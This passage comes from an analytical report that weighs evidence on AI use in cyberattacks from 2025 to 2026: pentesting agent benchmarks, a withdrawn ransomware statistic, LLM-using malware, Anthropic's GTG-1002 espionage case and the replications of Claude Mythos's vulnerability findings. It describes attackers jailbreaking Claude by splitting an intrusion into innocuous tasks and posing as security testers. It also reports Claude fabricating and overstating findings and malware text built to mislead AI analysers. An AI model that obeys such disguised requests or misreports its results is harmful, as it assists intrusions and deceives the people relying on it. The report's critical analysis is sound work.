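| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

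The better version of ARTEMIS came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It would have come third if ranked by number of valid findings instead of points, because another professional had more findings (13) but earned fewer points. The GPT-5 version beat five professionals, one of them by only 0.2 points.

The agents submitted many more false positives than the professionals. The paper's percentages imply that 14 of the agents' 41 findings in the table were false, compared with 2 of the professionals' 71. The two ARTEMIS entries had two and five false findings, despite the system's checking module. In one case, ARTEMIS reported a successful login after the server had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at a browser would have noticed. The score did not subtract points for false findings.

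ARTEMIS also had trouble with graphical interfaces, and it missed a serious flaw in a remote-control system that eight of the ten professionals found. But it worked from the command line, which let it find a flaw in an old server that every professional missed because their browsers refused to open the server's page. When the researchers later gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each at least once, which suggests that it could carry out the attacks but often failed to recognise where to look.

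The agent design mattered as much as the model. GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS but 19.4 in CyAgent. On Cybench's short puzzles, the two agents had scored almost the same with GPT-5, at 48.6% and 45.9%. Two other agents, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused the task and found nothing, while ARTEMIS used the same underlying models without a refusal. Someone who had tested only those two agents could have badly underestimated the models.

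The paper's summary reports ARTEMIS's second place close to a comparison of its $18 hourly cost with $60 for a professional, but the two results come from different versions. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. The $18 version used GPT-5, and five of its 11 findings were false. The $60 figure is based on an average salary and leaves out an employer's other costs.

Lin and colleagues note that the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. Professional tests usually last one or two weeks, and the highest-scoring professional had already scouted the network from outside before receiving the equipment. The study had too few participants for reliable statistical comparisons. The results are good evidence that a 2025 agent could compete with professionals over ten hours on this network, but they don't show whether it would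 have escaped detection.

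## 2025: claims about AI in real attacks

In 2025, a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security attributed 80.83% of some 2,800 ransomware incidents to groups using AI. Seven months later, Anthropic reported that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations.

No sound evidence supports the ransomware figure, and MIT Sloan withdrew the paper. The espionage campaign probably happened much as Anthropic described, but Anthropic never made clear what the 80 to 90 percent was a percentage of.

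### Eight groups out of ten

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, counted ransomware incidents by the group responsible. They then classified the groups, not the incidents, as using AI or not. They give a total of 2,811 incidents and attribute 2,272 of them to eight "AI-enabled" groups:

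2,272 ÷ 2,811 = 80.83%

The 2,811 incidents seem to be those of ten groups, rather than all the ransomware incidents on record. A table later in the paper lists the ten groups, and their incidents for 2024 add up to exactly 2,811. The version below adds the source that the researchers cite beside each AI-enabled group.

| Group | Incidents in 2024 | Counted as AI-enabled | Source cited |
|---|---|---|---|
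| LockBit | 815 | Yes | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | Yes | US government advisory |
| Play | 340 | No | None |
| Akira | 314 | Yes | Web page predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| Medusa | 199 | No | None |
| BlackBasta | 189 | Yes | US government advisory |
| ALPHV | 155 | Yes | US government advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Yes | Security company's account of stopping an attack |
| DragonForce | 84 | Yes | Notice of an attack on one company |
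| FunkSec | 74 | Yes | Report on the group's alleged use of AI |

The eight groups marked "yes" add up to exactly 2,272. The researchers don't explain how they got their total, but two exact matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The 80.83% therefore appears to be the eight groups' share of the total for ten groups the researchers selected, not a share of all ransomware. In the heading of their table, the researchers label all ten groups "AI associated", which would make the share 100%. Clop, which they present elsewhere as a strong example of AI-powered ransomware, is not among the ten.

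According to a chart caption in the same paper, the ten groups carried out almost 80% of all ransomware attacks. If that is right, the eight AI-enabled groups carried out about 65% of all attacks, since 0.81 × 0.80 ≈ 0.65. The paper also dates the 2,811 incidents inconsistently, to 2024 in one place and to 2023 and 2024 together in another, although the same ten groups had 2,751 further incidents in 2023.

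The evidence for the labels is thin. Judging by their titles, only two of the eight cited sources are about AI, and the one on Akira is a forecast for the year after the incidents. The researchers also cite a Microsoft post and a public list of attackers said to use AI, but they don't connect either to particular ransomware groups. FunkSec, which accounts for 74 incidents (2.6% of the total), is the only group for which they cite a source about alleged past use of AI.

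Even correctly labeling a group as an AI user does not show how many of its attacks involved AI. Suppose a group carries out 300 attacks and uses a chatbot to translate the ransom notes in three of them. This method would count all 300 as AI attacks, although AI played only a small part in three of them.

The researchers themselves also exaggerated the role of AI, before any journalist had read the paper. Their statistics section attributes the incidents to "threat actors utilizing AI", but their summary says that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks" and that AI is now "automating entire attack sequences".

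The same problem can affect other counts, such as CrowdStrike's count of attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries". That label describes the attackers, so the count doesn't show how many of the attacks used AI.

### The critics, the withdrawal and the afterlife of the figure

The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and "almost complete nonsense", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). He objected that the paper gave no evidence for its description of almost every major ransomware group as using AI. Beaumont monitored many of the groups himself and said the description was untrue.

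Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017, made similar objections. He wrote that the researchers counted a group if it was known to use AI "for anything in any capacity", and never explained how they knew. He had tracked many of the groups in his job and said they did not use AI. Both men relied on private knowledge that outsiders can't check, but it was up to the researchers to prove their claim, and the sources they cited don't prove it.

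Hutchins also pointed out that several of the groups had disappeared before 2023, one of them before the release of the first GPT model. This is a fair criticism of the paper's examples, which include the defunct groups Maze and REvil. The researchers also describe WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017, as AI-powered attacks. Hutchins's criticism does not directly affect the 80.83% figure, because all eight groups in that calculation had incidents in 2024.

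Beaumont also reported that Michael Siegel, the MIT researcher who led the study, had an advisory role at Safe Security that the paper did not disclose. The title page does show that two of the four authors worked for the company, one of them as a co-founder. The paper recommends using AI to estimate a company's cyber risk and cites Safe Security's website in support. The calculation fails regardless of the authors' motives, but the paper should have disclosed any such tie to readers who saw MIT's name on the figure.

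MIT Sloan removed the paper and posted a notice that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel told reporters that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware attacks was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare. Without a way to measure AI use in these attacks, nobody can show that it is increasing or support the paper's figure, which was given to two decimal places.

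A usable measurement would start with a random sample of incidents and record the evidence for or against AI use in each, including cases where investigators can't tell. Suppose they examine 100 incidents and find good evidence of AI in 10, good evidence against it in 30, and nothing decisive in 60. The true share in the sample is then between 10% and 70%, and an honest report would give that range instead of a precise figure such as 80.83%.

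No revised version of the paper appears to have followed. Church's rewritten article on MIT Sloan's website, *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, no longer includes the figure. According to an editor's note, the school removed references to a paper that "is being updated".

By then the figure had spread. Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware* records that the school had promoted it in a post titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence". Rosenquist (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks*, repeated the figure and directed readers to the MIT copy of the paper. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, wrote that AI had "powered" the attacks and that the statistic came from "comprehensive, real-world data". Mugglehead, a business news site, credited the figure to "MIT scholars", although half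 the authors worked for Safe Security. These articles remain online, so readers can still find the figure without learning that MIT Sloan withdrew the paper.

There is also a more general reason to doubt that most ransomware groups had rebuilt their methods around AI by 2024. *Beyond the Hype*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that criminals usually innovate when they lose a source of income, not when a new technology appears. Groups whose old methods still paid well would have had little reason to change them. This argument can't rule out minor uses of AI, such as writing emails, and it is weak evidence about attackers who have more to gain from a change.

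### PromptLock and five malware families

In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had discovered PromptLock, which it described as the first known AI-powered ransomware. PromptLock turned out to be a prototype built by researchers at New York University, as Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project* reports. The researchers called it "Ransomware 3.0".

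Unlike ordinary ransomware, which contains the code for its attack, PromptLock contained written instructions for a language model, which generated the code while the program was running. The model was gpt-oss:20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and run on their own computer. PromptLock therefore did not have to contact OpenAI's servers, where the company might have noticed and blocked the requests.

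ESET had found a real program that used AI in the way ESET described, but no criminal had written it and it had no victims. A malware sample shows that somebody built a program, but investigators need other evidence, such as an infected company or a ransom demand, to show that somebody used it in an attack. PromptLock is therefore good evidence that ransomware of this kind was possible in 2025, but it is no evidence that criminals had adopted it.

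In November 2025, Google's threat intelligence group published a broader survey describing five malware families with some connection to language models, including PromptLock. Google classed PromptLock and another family, PromptFlux, as experimental. PromptFlux prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite the malware's code so that antivirus programs would not recognise it, but Google judged that the version it examined could not yet compromise a victim's device or network.

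Google had seen the other three families in real operations. The Russian state hacking group APT28 used PromptSteal against Ukraine. The program queried a language model for commands to collect files and information from an infected computer, and Google called it the first malware it had seen querying a language model in a live operation. QuietVault stole developers' login credentials and used AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to look for more. FruitShell contained text meant to mislead AI systems that defenders use to analyse malware, but it did not use AI to attack.

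Calling these "five families of AI malware" would be misleading, because two were experiments and one was designed to get past AI. The survey also gave no total number of malware families or attacks to compare them with. It showed that a few attackers had begun to build language models into their tools, but not that the practice was common or that it made the attacks more successful.

### What GTG-1002 automated

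Eight days after Google's report, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which describes an operation in which an AI agent apparently carried out most of the intrusion. Anthropic calls the group behind it GTG-1002 and judges with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsors it. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and banned the group's accounts over the following ten days. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions.

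The operators had built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The system divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and gave them to several copies of Claude. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Claude scouted the targets' networks, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords, and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Human operators chose the targets and had to approve the move from scouting to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials, and the final selection of data to take.

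Anthropic has described the 80 to 90 percent figure in several ways. In the full report, it is a share of "tactical operations" or "all tactical work", while people contributed 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". In a shorter summary on Anthropic's website, it is a share of "the campaign". Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, gave two more descriptions in sworn testimony to Congress in December 2025, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). In his written statement, it is a share of the campaign's tasks, but he told the hearing that it was a share of the work that had previously required humans.

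These are different quantities. Suppose an attack consists of 1,000 machine actions and five human decisions. Counted by actions, the machine's share is

1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 5) = 99.5%.

But the whole attack may depend on the five decisions. If the system waits for approval before it uses an exploit, the attack stops when the operator is absent. The same attack is 0% automated if only decisions about whether to continue are counted. Both numbers are correct, but a defender can't tell from either one alone how much the attacker still needs skilled people.

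The campaign Anthropic reported resembled this example. The company described thousands of requests at the peak and perhaps four to six critical human decisions per campaign. Counting requests against decisions would put the AI's share above 99%, so the published figure must come from some other calculation.

The figure doesn't clearly come from working time either. The full report gives the times Claude and the operators spent on two parts of the operation. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. These ranges put Claude's share of the time between 86% and 99% in both parts.

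Counting the steps in these two examples gives a closer match. The first lists 14 steps by Claude and two by a person (88% by Claude), and the second lists nine and two (82%). Anthropic doesn't say that it counted steps, and refers only to an analysis of the operation's tempo, request volume and activity patterns. The count would also depend on how finely someone divided the work, and it would give "approves exploitation" the same weight as "maps attack surface".

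The figure for "tactical" work excludes some of the hardest work. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the system around Claude was the hardest part and "human intensive". Anthropic could also see only what the operators did with Claude, not the time they spent planning, preparing servers or using other tools. The group seems to have handed its access to other teams after the first intrusions, and Anthropic would have seen little of their work. The human share of the whole operation was therefore probably larger than 10 to 20 percent.

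A high degree of automation is also not new. A conventional network scanner can check 10,000 possible entry points after a person types one command, which makes it 99.99% automated by count. It is more useful to compare the human labour used in the operation with what it would have needed without AI. Klein and Graham both estimated that the operation would have taken a team of about ten. If one operator replaced ten people, the labour fell by about 90%, which happens to fit the published range. But Graham called the estimate preliminary, and it leaves out the people who built the system.

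### Speed, fabrication and the number of victims

Anthropic first claimed in its web summary that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. It corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". The corrected rate is still too fast for a person typing commands, so it is good evidence of automation. But it can't show how much of the judgement came from Claude, because a simple script can work just as fast.

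Anthropic itself reported that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work or by presenting public information as a secret discovery. The operators had to check its results, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It also makes the percentage harder to interpret, because time Claude spent on passwords that did not work counts as AI work even though it brought the attackers no closer to their goal. A less reliable agent could even appear to do a larger share of the work by wasting more effort.

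Other accounts changed the number of victims or the location of the targets. CyberScoop's article opened by saying that the group had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, but 30 was the number of targets. After the hearing, Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* referred to "approximately 30 US targets", although Graham's written testimony had described the targets as systems of foreign governments and global companies. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacks, can be read as saying that the group stole data from all 30. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* made the opposite error, saying that the attack "was prevented" when some intrusions had succeeded.

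### The objections and the answers

Critics pointed to the small number of successes. SC Media put the success rate at roughly 10–17%, assuming that a "handful" means three to five of the 30 targets. It suggested that either the defences had worked or the AI had serious limitations. Nobody has published the success rate of comparable human teams against similar targets, so it is unclear whether 10–17% is low. A low rate also matters less to an attacker who can try many targets at once with little labour, and a spy may consider one intrusion into a government agency worth the whole effort.

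Another objection was that the group used ordinary tools. Beaumont described the techniques as "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Anthropic's own report says that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source software for security testing, and Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. The absence of new techniques doesn't contradict the company's claim that AI had reduced the labour needed to combine existing tools.

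Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but noted that outsiders still did not know "which tasks were truly accelerated by AI" and which tasks standard tools could have done as well. They also didn't know how often people had to intervene. Anthropic has not published the records that would answer these questions. Its estimate of a ten-person team comes closest to an answer, but the company has not explained how it arrived at that figure.

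Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of AI models than everyone else. He asked why the models gave attackers 90 percent of what they wanted while other users had to deal with flattery, refusals and hallucinations. Part of the answer is in Anthropic's report. The attackers also had to deal with hallucinations, and they got around refusals by disguising the tasks. The 80 to 90 percent figure also refers to work attempted, not to results the attackers wanted.

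The most common complaint about Anthropic's report was that it lacked technical evidence. After an intrusion, investigators usually publish indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses the attackers used or fingerprints of their files. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that other defenders can use these to look for the same attack. Anthropic's report contained none and did not name the tools. According to The Stack, a security specialist who writes as djnn concluded that the report "smells like bullshit".

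Klein replied that Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements, but did not want to release them to the general public. Graham told Congress the same. Private sharing can protect the organisations that receive the data, so defenders may have received "actionable intelligence" even though Beaumont said the public report contained none. But private sharing doesn't let the public check the claim. MITRE's catalogue entry can't replace such a check, because it appears to rest on Anthropic's account and lists the stages of the attack in almost the same words.

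The attribution to China is also hard to check. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, and targets that suited Chinese intelligence. He also said the attackers kept office hours and did not work at weekends or during one Chinese holiday. He said he could not reveal all the evidence. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would choose an American model whose owner was likely to notice, and speculated that the group wanted attention. Her question about motive is reasonable, but it is not evidence that someone else was responsible.

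These claims are hard to check partly because different investigators see different parts of an attack. An AI company can read the requests to its model but sees little of what happens elsewhere. A security firm called in by a victim can examine the damaged network but usually can't tell whether a person or a model typed the commands. In October 2025, the security firm Volexity published both indicators and a description of methods for a different group, which it believed was linked to China and used language models. It warned that no single piece of data could prove such use, and relied on several signs, including "nonsensical decisions". A convincing case would combine the AI company's records with evidence from the victim's network, but in 2025 the public rarely had both for the same attack.

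### Later evidence, from 2026

Anthropic's later findings support the substance of the 2025 report, but not its percentage. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company says GTG-1002's method "has now proliferated" to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Freely available software now reproduces much of the system that GTG-1002's operators had to build themselves. This weakens the 2025 argument that such attacks need a skilled team to prepare them, even if people still set the targets and review the stolen data.

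In one case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents modified and rebuilt it until the product no longer detected it. In another case, a single French-speaking activist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and broke into at least four sites with it.

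The WordPress case and the work of a Chinese-speaking group, whose members included two undergraduates, both go beyond the combination of ordinary tools that critics had found unimpressive in 2025. The group's AI agents searched security products for new flaws around the clock, and one of these efforts produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. These may not all be real, although the group did confirm several flaws in one product in its own laboratory.

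The 2026 report also addresses some of the complaints about evidence by including indicators of compromise for several of the groups. Microsoft had independently reported in July that the Russian group infected people through hotel Wi-Fi, which supports Anthropic's account of how the group reached its victims, but not necessarily its account of what AI contributed. None of this directly confirms the GTG-1002 campaign, and almost all of it comes from Anthropic. But it makes the 2025 account more plausible, because the kind of operation that critics doubted has since been reported repeatedly and in more technical detail.

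Unclear percentages were still appearing in 2026. In one case that year, an attacker took about 34 hours to copy more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which gave access to the systems of over 40 organisations. Anthropic writes that AI agents "performed nearly all of the work", again without saying how it measured the work. The number of tokens and the time taken are more informative, because another investigator could in principle check them and compare them with an attack carried out without AI.

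ZeroFox, a company that sells threat intelligence, describes in *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats* (2026) what it calls the first documented ransomware operation driven from start to finish by an AI agent. If ZeroFox is right, a real case of AI ransomware appeared within about a year of the PromptLock episode, after which some people had dismissed the threat. But a first documented case in 2026 also counts against the MIT Sloan paper, in which Siegel and colleagues claimed, in a study of incidents from 2023 and 2024, that AI was already automating entire attacks.

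These cases still can't show what share of attacks involves AI. Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report are its most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. Its larger data set covers 832 accounts that it banned for breaking its rules on hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, which it found through automated checks and its own investigations. The data set leaves out attackers who escaped notice or used other companies' models, and it has no attacks without AI for comparison. An increase in bans could result from more attackers or better detection.

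The cases also understate what the best models could do for an attacker. Anthropic found that the groups in its 2026 report had used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models for hacking, but found no such activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models.

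## April 2026: Claude Mythos Preview and attempts to repeat its discoveries

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Within two days, the security company AISLE reported that eight small or cheap models all recognised the flaw Anthropic described in most detail. But AISLE had given the models the faulty function, so they did not have to search for it. Stronger replications later showed that public models can find some of the same flaws, and new ones too, if someone builds a suitable system around them.

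### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic wrote in its launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws. It gave Mythos to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published the technical evidence the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They gave copies of the model a program's source code, a way to run the program and a short request to find a vulnerability. They had each copy concentrate on a different file, starting with the files the model had ranked as most likely to contain flaws.

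One of the showcased flaws was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Anthropic's roughly one thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

The other main example was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related operating system. It let anyone on the internet take full control of a server running a certain file-sharing service. Mythos found the flaw and wrote a working exploit with no human help after the initial request. Carlini and colleagues note that another company had used Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, to exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

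Outsiders could check very few of the other flaws, because more than 99% were still unfixed and publishing the details would have helped attackers. For some, Anthropic published a hash of its report. Once the report is released, readers can hash it and confirm that it existed in April, but a match doesn't show that the flaw is real.

Anthropic also ran Mythos and two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, once from each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source projects, and graded the worst crash from each run on five levels. The earlier models each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, and Mythos caused 595, a little over twice as many. Since Mythos cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.6, it may have had no advantage per dollar in finding these minor crashes. The larger difference was in how far it could take a flaw. Only Mythos reached the highest level,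 control over what the program does next, and it did so on ten targets.

### From 198 reviews to thousands of flaws

Professional reviewers had examined only 198 of the model's reports, a small part of the total, and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if the remaining reports were equally good, the model had found more than a thousand other critical flaws and thousands of other high-severity ones.

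Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected in its headline that the claim relied on "just 198 manual reviews". The sample's size is a smaller problem than how it was chosen. A random sample of 198 would be enough to estimate the 89% to within about four or five percentage points, but Anthropic had sent its reviewers the bugs that looked most severe. The 89% also measures agreement about severity, not the false-positive rate, and Carlini and colleagues did not say how many of the 198 reports the reviewers had rejected as false.

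A larger check followed in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May. By then Mythos had reported 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) deserved a high or critical rating. Applying that share to the whole group gives

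6,202 × 0.624 ≈ 3,870 high or critical flaws.

The claim of "thousands" therefore held up, but more than a third of the findings that Mythos had rated high or critical were less serious or not real. This was much worse than the 89% agreement in April had suggested. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that XBOW, a company that sells AI security testing, considered Mythos extremely powerful for auditing source code but similarly found that it sometimes overstated the practical importance of a flaw.

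Software maintainers gave findings lower severity ratings than Anthropic's reviewers did. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, September 2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity also found 245 withdrawn entries and only 202 fixed ones, and questioned Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of findings were real. The withdrawals don't refute that figure, because they made up 9% of the 2,736 entries and most of the others were still waiting for a fix. Garrity's complaint about the record-keeping is stronger, because Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws at the time, more than twice as many as its ledger.

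By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had listed 37,966 possible flaws on the dashboard. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and judged 6,009 of them (94.2%) to be real. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports and fixed 629 of the flaws. These figures cover all severities and include findings by other Claude models, so they don't measure Mythos alone. Anthropic also counts a flaw as real if someone else had already reported it or if maintainers decide not to fix it. Still, claiming thousands of real flaws no longer requires extrapolating from 198 reviews.

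### Eight models and one function

AISLE sells an AI system that finds and repairs flaws, and had been running it on open-source software since mid-2025. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the strength of such work lies in "the system, not the model". To test this, he gave eight models the FreeBSD function that contained the flaw. He also told them that the function handled data from the network and that the sender supplied the value the code failed to check. All eight recognised the flaw after a single question, without using tools. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters at a time, very few by current standards, and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

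This experiment tested whether models could recognize a flaw in a function they were given. The function takes up about 60 of the roughly 7.5 million lines of source code in FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system, and Mythos had worked through hundreds of files to reach it. Fort acknowledged that the experiment did not test discovery across a codebase, but argued that a well-designed system would isolate small pieces of code before questioning the model. A system can do this without knowing where the flaw is by giving the model every function in turn. The model must then avoid reporting flaws in harmless functions, which the eight-out-of-eight test did not measure because it contained no harmless code.

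Chase Brower, a reader, gave one of the models the repaired function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six models three times on each version. They flagged the faulty version in all 18 runs and the repaired version in 12 of 18. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, was right every time. The models' explanations of the faulty version were mostly correct, so they weren't simply guessing, but most models could not tell when a repair had made the code safe.

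Large models also make this mistake. Fort showed more than 25 models a short piece of code that looks vulnerable but isn't. The small GPT-OSS-20b correctly explained why it was harmless, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several larger OpenAI models flagged it as vulnerable. The test was a single textbook exercise and did not include Mythos, so it can't show that small models are better in general.

The results for the OpenBSD flaw were much weaker. Only GPT-OSS-120b explained it fully, and one other model, Kimi K2, came close. Qwen3 32B, which had recognised the FreeBSD flaw, called the OpenBSD code "robust". The models had also received a strong hint. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that the prompt told them to consider how the code compared numbers that had wrapped around past their maximum, which is the central mistake in the flaw.

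None of the models built an exploit either. They described how one might work, and some proposed ways around an obstacle that Mythos had overcome differently, but Fort did not test them. Fort wrote that the experiments did not show that open models could discover and exploit the flaw on their own.

### What a false alarm costs

Suppose a codebase has 10,000 functions and 10 of them contain a real flaw. A detector catches all 10 but also wrongly flags 20% of the others. The number of false alarms is

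(10,000 − 10) × 0.20 = 1,998.

The detector has produced 2,008 warnings, of which 10 (0.5%) are real. If a person needs half an hour to check each warning, the whole list takes about 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work. On a test made up only of faulty functions, the same detector would score 100%.

A false-alarm rate of 12 in 18, as on the repaired FreeBSD function, would produce 6,660 false alarms in this codebase. The actual rate would probably be lower, because ordinary code looks much less like flawed code than a repaired function does. But it would have to fall to about 0.1% before real flaws made up half of the warnings.

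The 20% in the example is the share of harmless functions that the detector flags, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's 94.2%, which is the share of reported findings that are real. In the example, that share is 0.5%. Anthropic also filtered out false reports before a person saw them, using a tool that detects forbidden memory access while a program runs and a second copy of Mythos that reviewed each report. Mythos's low share of false reports is therefore partly due to the surrounding system, which supports Fort's broader argument.

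### Whole files and a whole kernel

About a week after the Mythos announcement, AISLE followed up with *System Over Model*, in which Fort described a simple scanner that runs every file through a cheap model and has the model re-examine its findings several times. Fort first tried it on the 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw. Three models were used in both this test and the earlier one on the function alone, with three runs per model on each version of the code.

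| Model | Function alone: flaw found | Function alone: false alarms after repair | Whole file: flaw found | Whole file: false alarms after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The scanner reduced false alarms from four to one, but the models also missed the flaw in three of nine runs. The whole-file columns count only warnings about this flaw, so they leave out any other false warnings in the same file.

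Fort then used GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, to run the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic checks. AISLE used stronger coding assistants to review the 30 to 40 findings with the highest confidence scores, and reported several bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one. The security team was investigating another, a memory error that had apparently been in the code for 26 years.

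Nobody had told the scanner where to look, so this test, unlike the eight-model test, involved discovery. It shows that a cheap model can find unknown bugs in a large, well-maintained codebase. But Fort tested the scanner on the Mythos flaw using only the file that contained it, so it's unclear whether anyone would have noticed that flaw among hundreds of competing warnings. Fort also did not say how many of the 30 to 40 findings were real.

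All of that weekend's work cost less than $100, and Fort contrasted the cheap model's price with the "tens of thousands of dollars" Anthropic quoted. The comparison is unfair for the FreeBSD flaw, because Anthropic's $20,000 paid for a search of OpenBSD that produced dozens of findings, while Fort's FreeBSD test began with the right file already chosen.

Vidoc Security, which also sells a flaw-finding tool, tested larger public models in *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*. Its researchers chose the file that contained each flaw. GPT-5.4 or Opus 4.6 then divided the file into sections and assigned an agent to each. The agents could consult the rest of the code. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs, as well as a flaw in the cryptography library Botan. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw all three times, and GPT-5.4 never did. Neither model fully identified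 the flaws in the video library FFmpeg or the cryptography library wolfSSL.

Five of the ten pairings of a model with a flaw were full reproductions, so the title overstates the results. Vidoc did not attempt any exploits or report how many false warnings the agents produced. The FreeBSD file alone had 42 sections, so 41 other agents could have raised a false warning. But the OpenBSD result is much better evidence than AISLE's, because Opus 4.6 repeatedly found a subtle flaw in a whole file.

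Semgrep, another company that sells code scanners, got the opposite result with simpler instructions. Its *Needles and haystacks* tested five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, by asking each one eight times to find the vulnerability in a file. None identified the FreeBSD or OpenBSD flaw, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, and most attempts failed even when Semgrep named the function.

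Opus 4.6 found both flaws every time in Vidoc's set-up and neither in Semgrep's. This is good evidence that the system around a model matters a great deal. It also counts against the idea that anyone with a public model and a plain request could already do what Mythos did. But eight failures aren't enough to show that Opus 4.6 would never succeed with a plain request, since Anthropic had made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD.

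### Reruns outside the companies

In *System Over Model, Tested*, the pseudonymous researcher clearbluejar, who teaches a course on such methods, ran AISLE's published scanner with two downloadable models. clearbluejar gave it about 50 files, or 20,000 lines, from the part of FreeBSD that contained the flaw Mythos found. This is a much smaller search than scanning the whole kernel but a harder test than scanning a single chosen file.

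A single run made both models look less capable than they were, because both seemed to miss the flaw. Gemma 4 31B described a safety check that the code did not contain and dismissed the problem. GPT-OSS-20b flagged the flaw but rated the finding valid in only one of three reviews, so the scanner dropped it. When clearbluejar reran Gemma on the faulty file, the model found the flaw in all 17 runs. The GPT-OSS-20b finding passed 11 of 14 repeated reviews.

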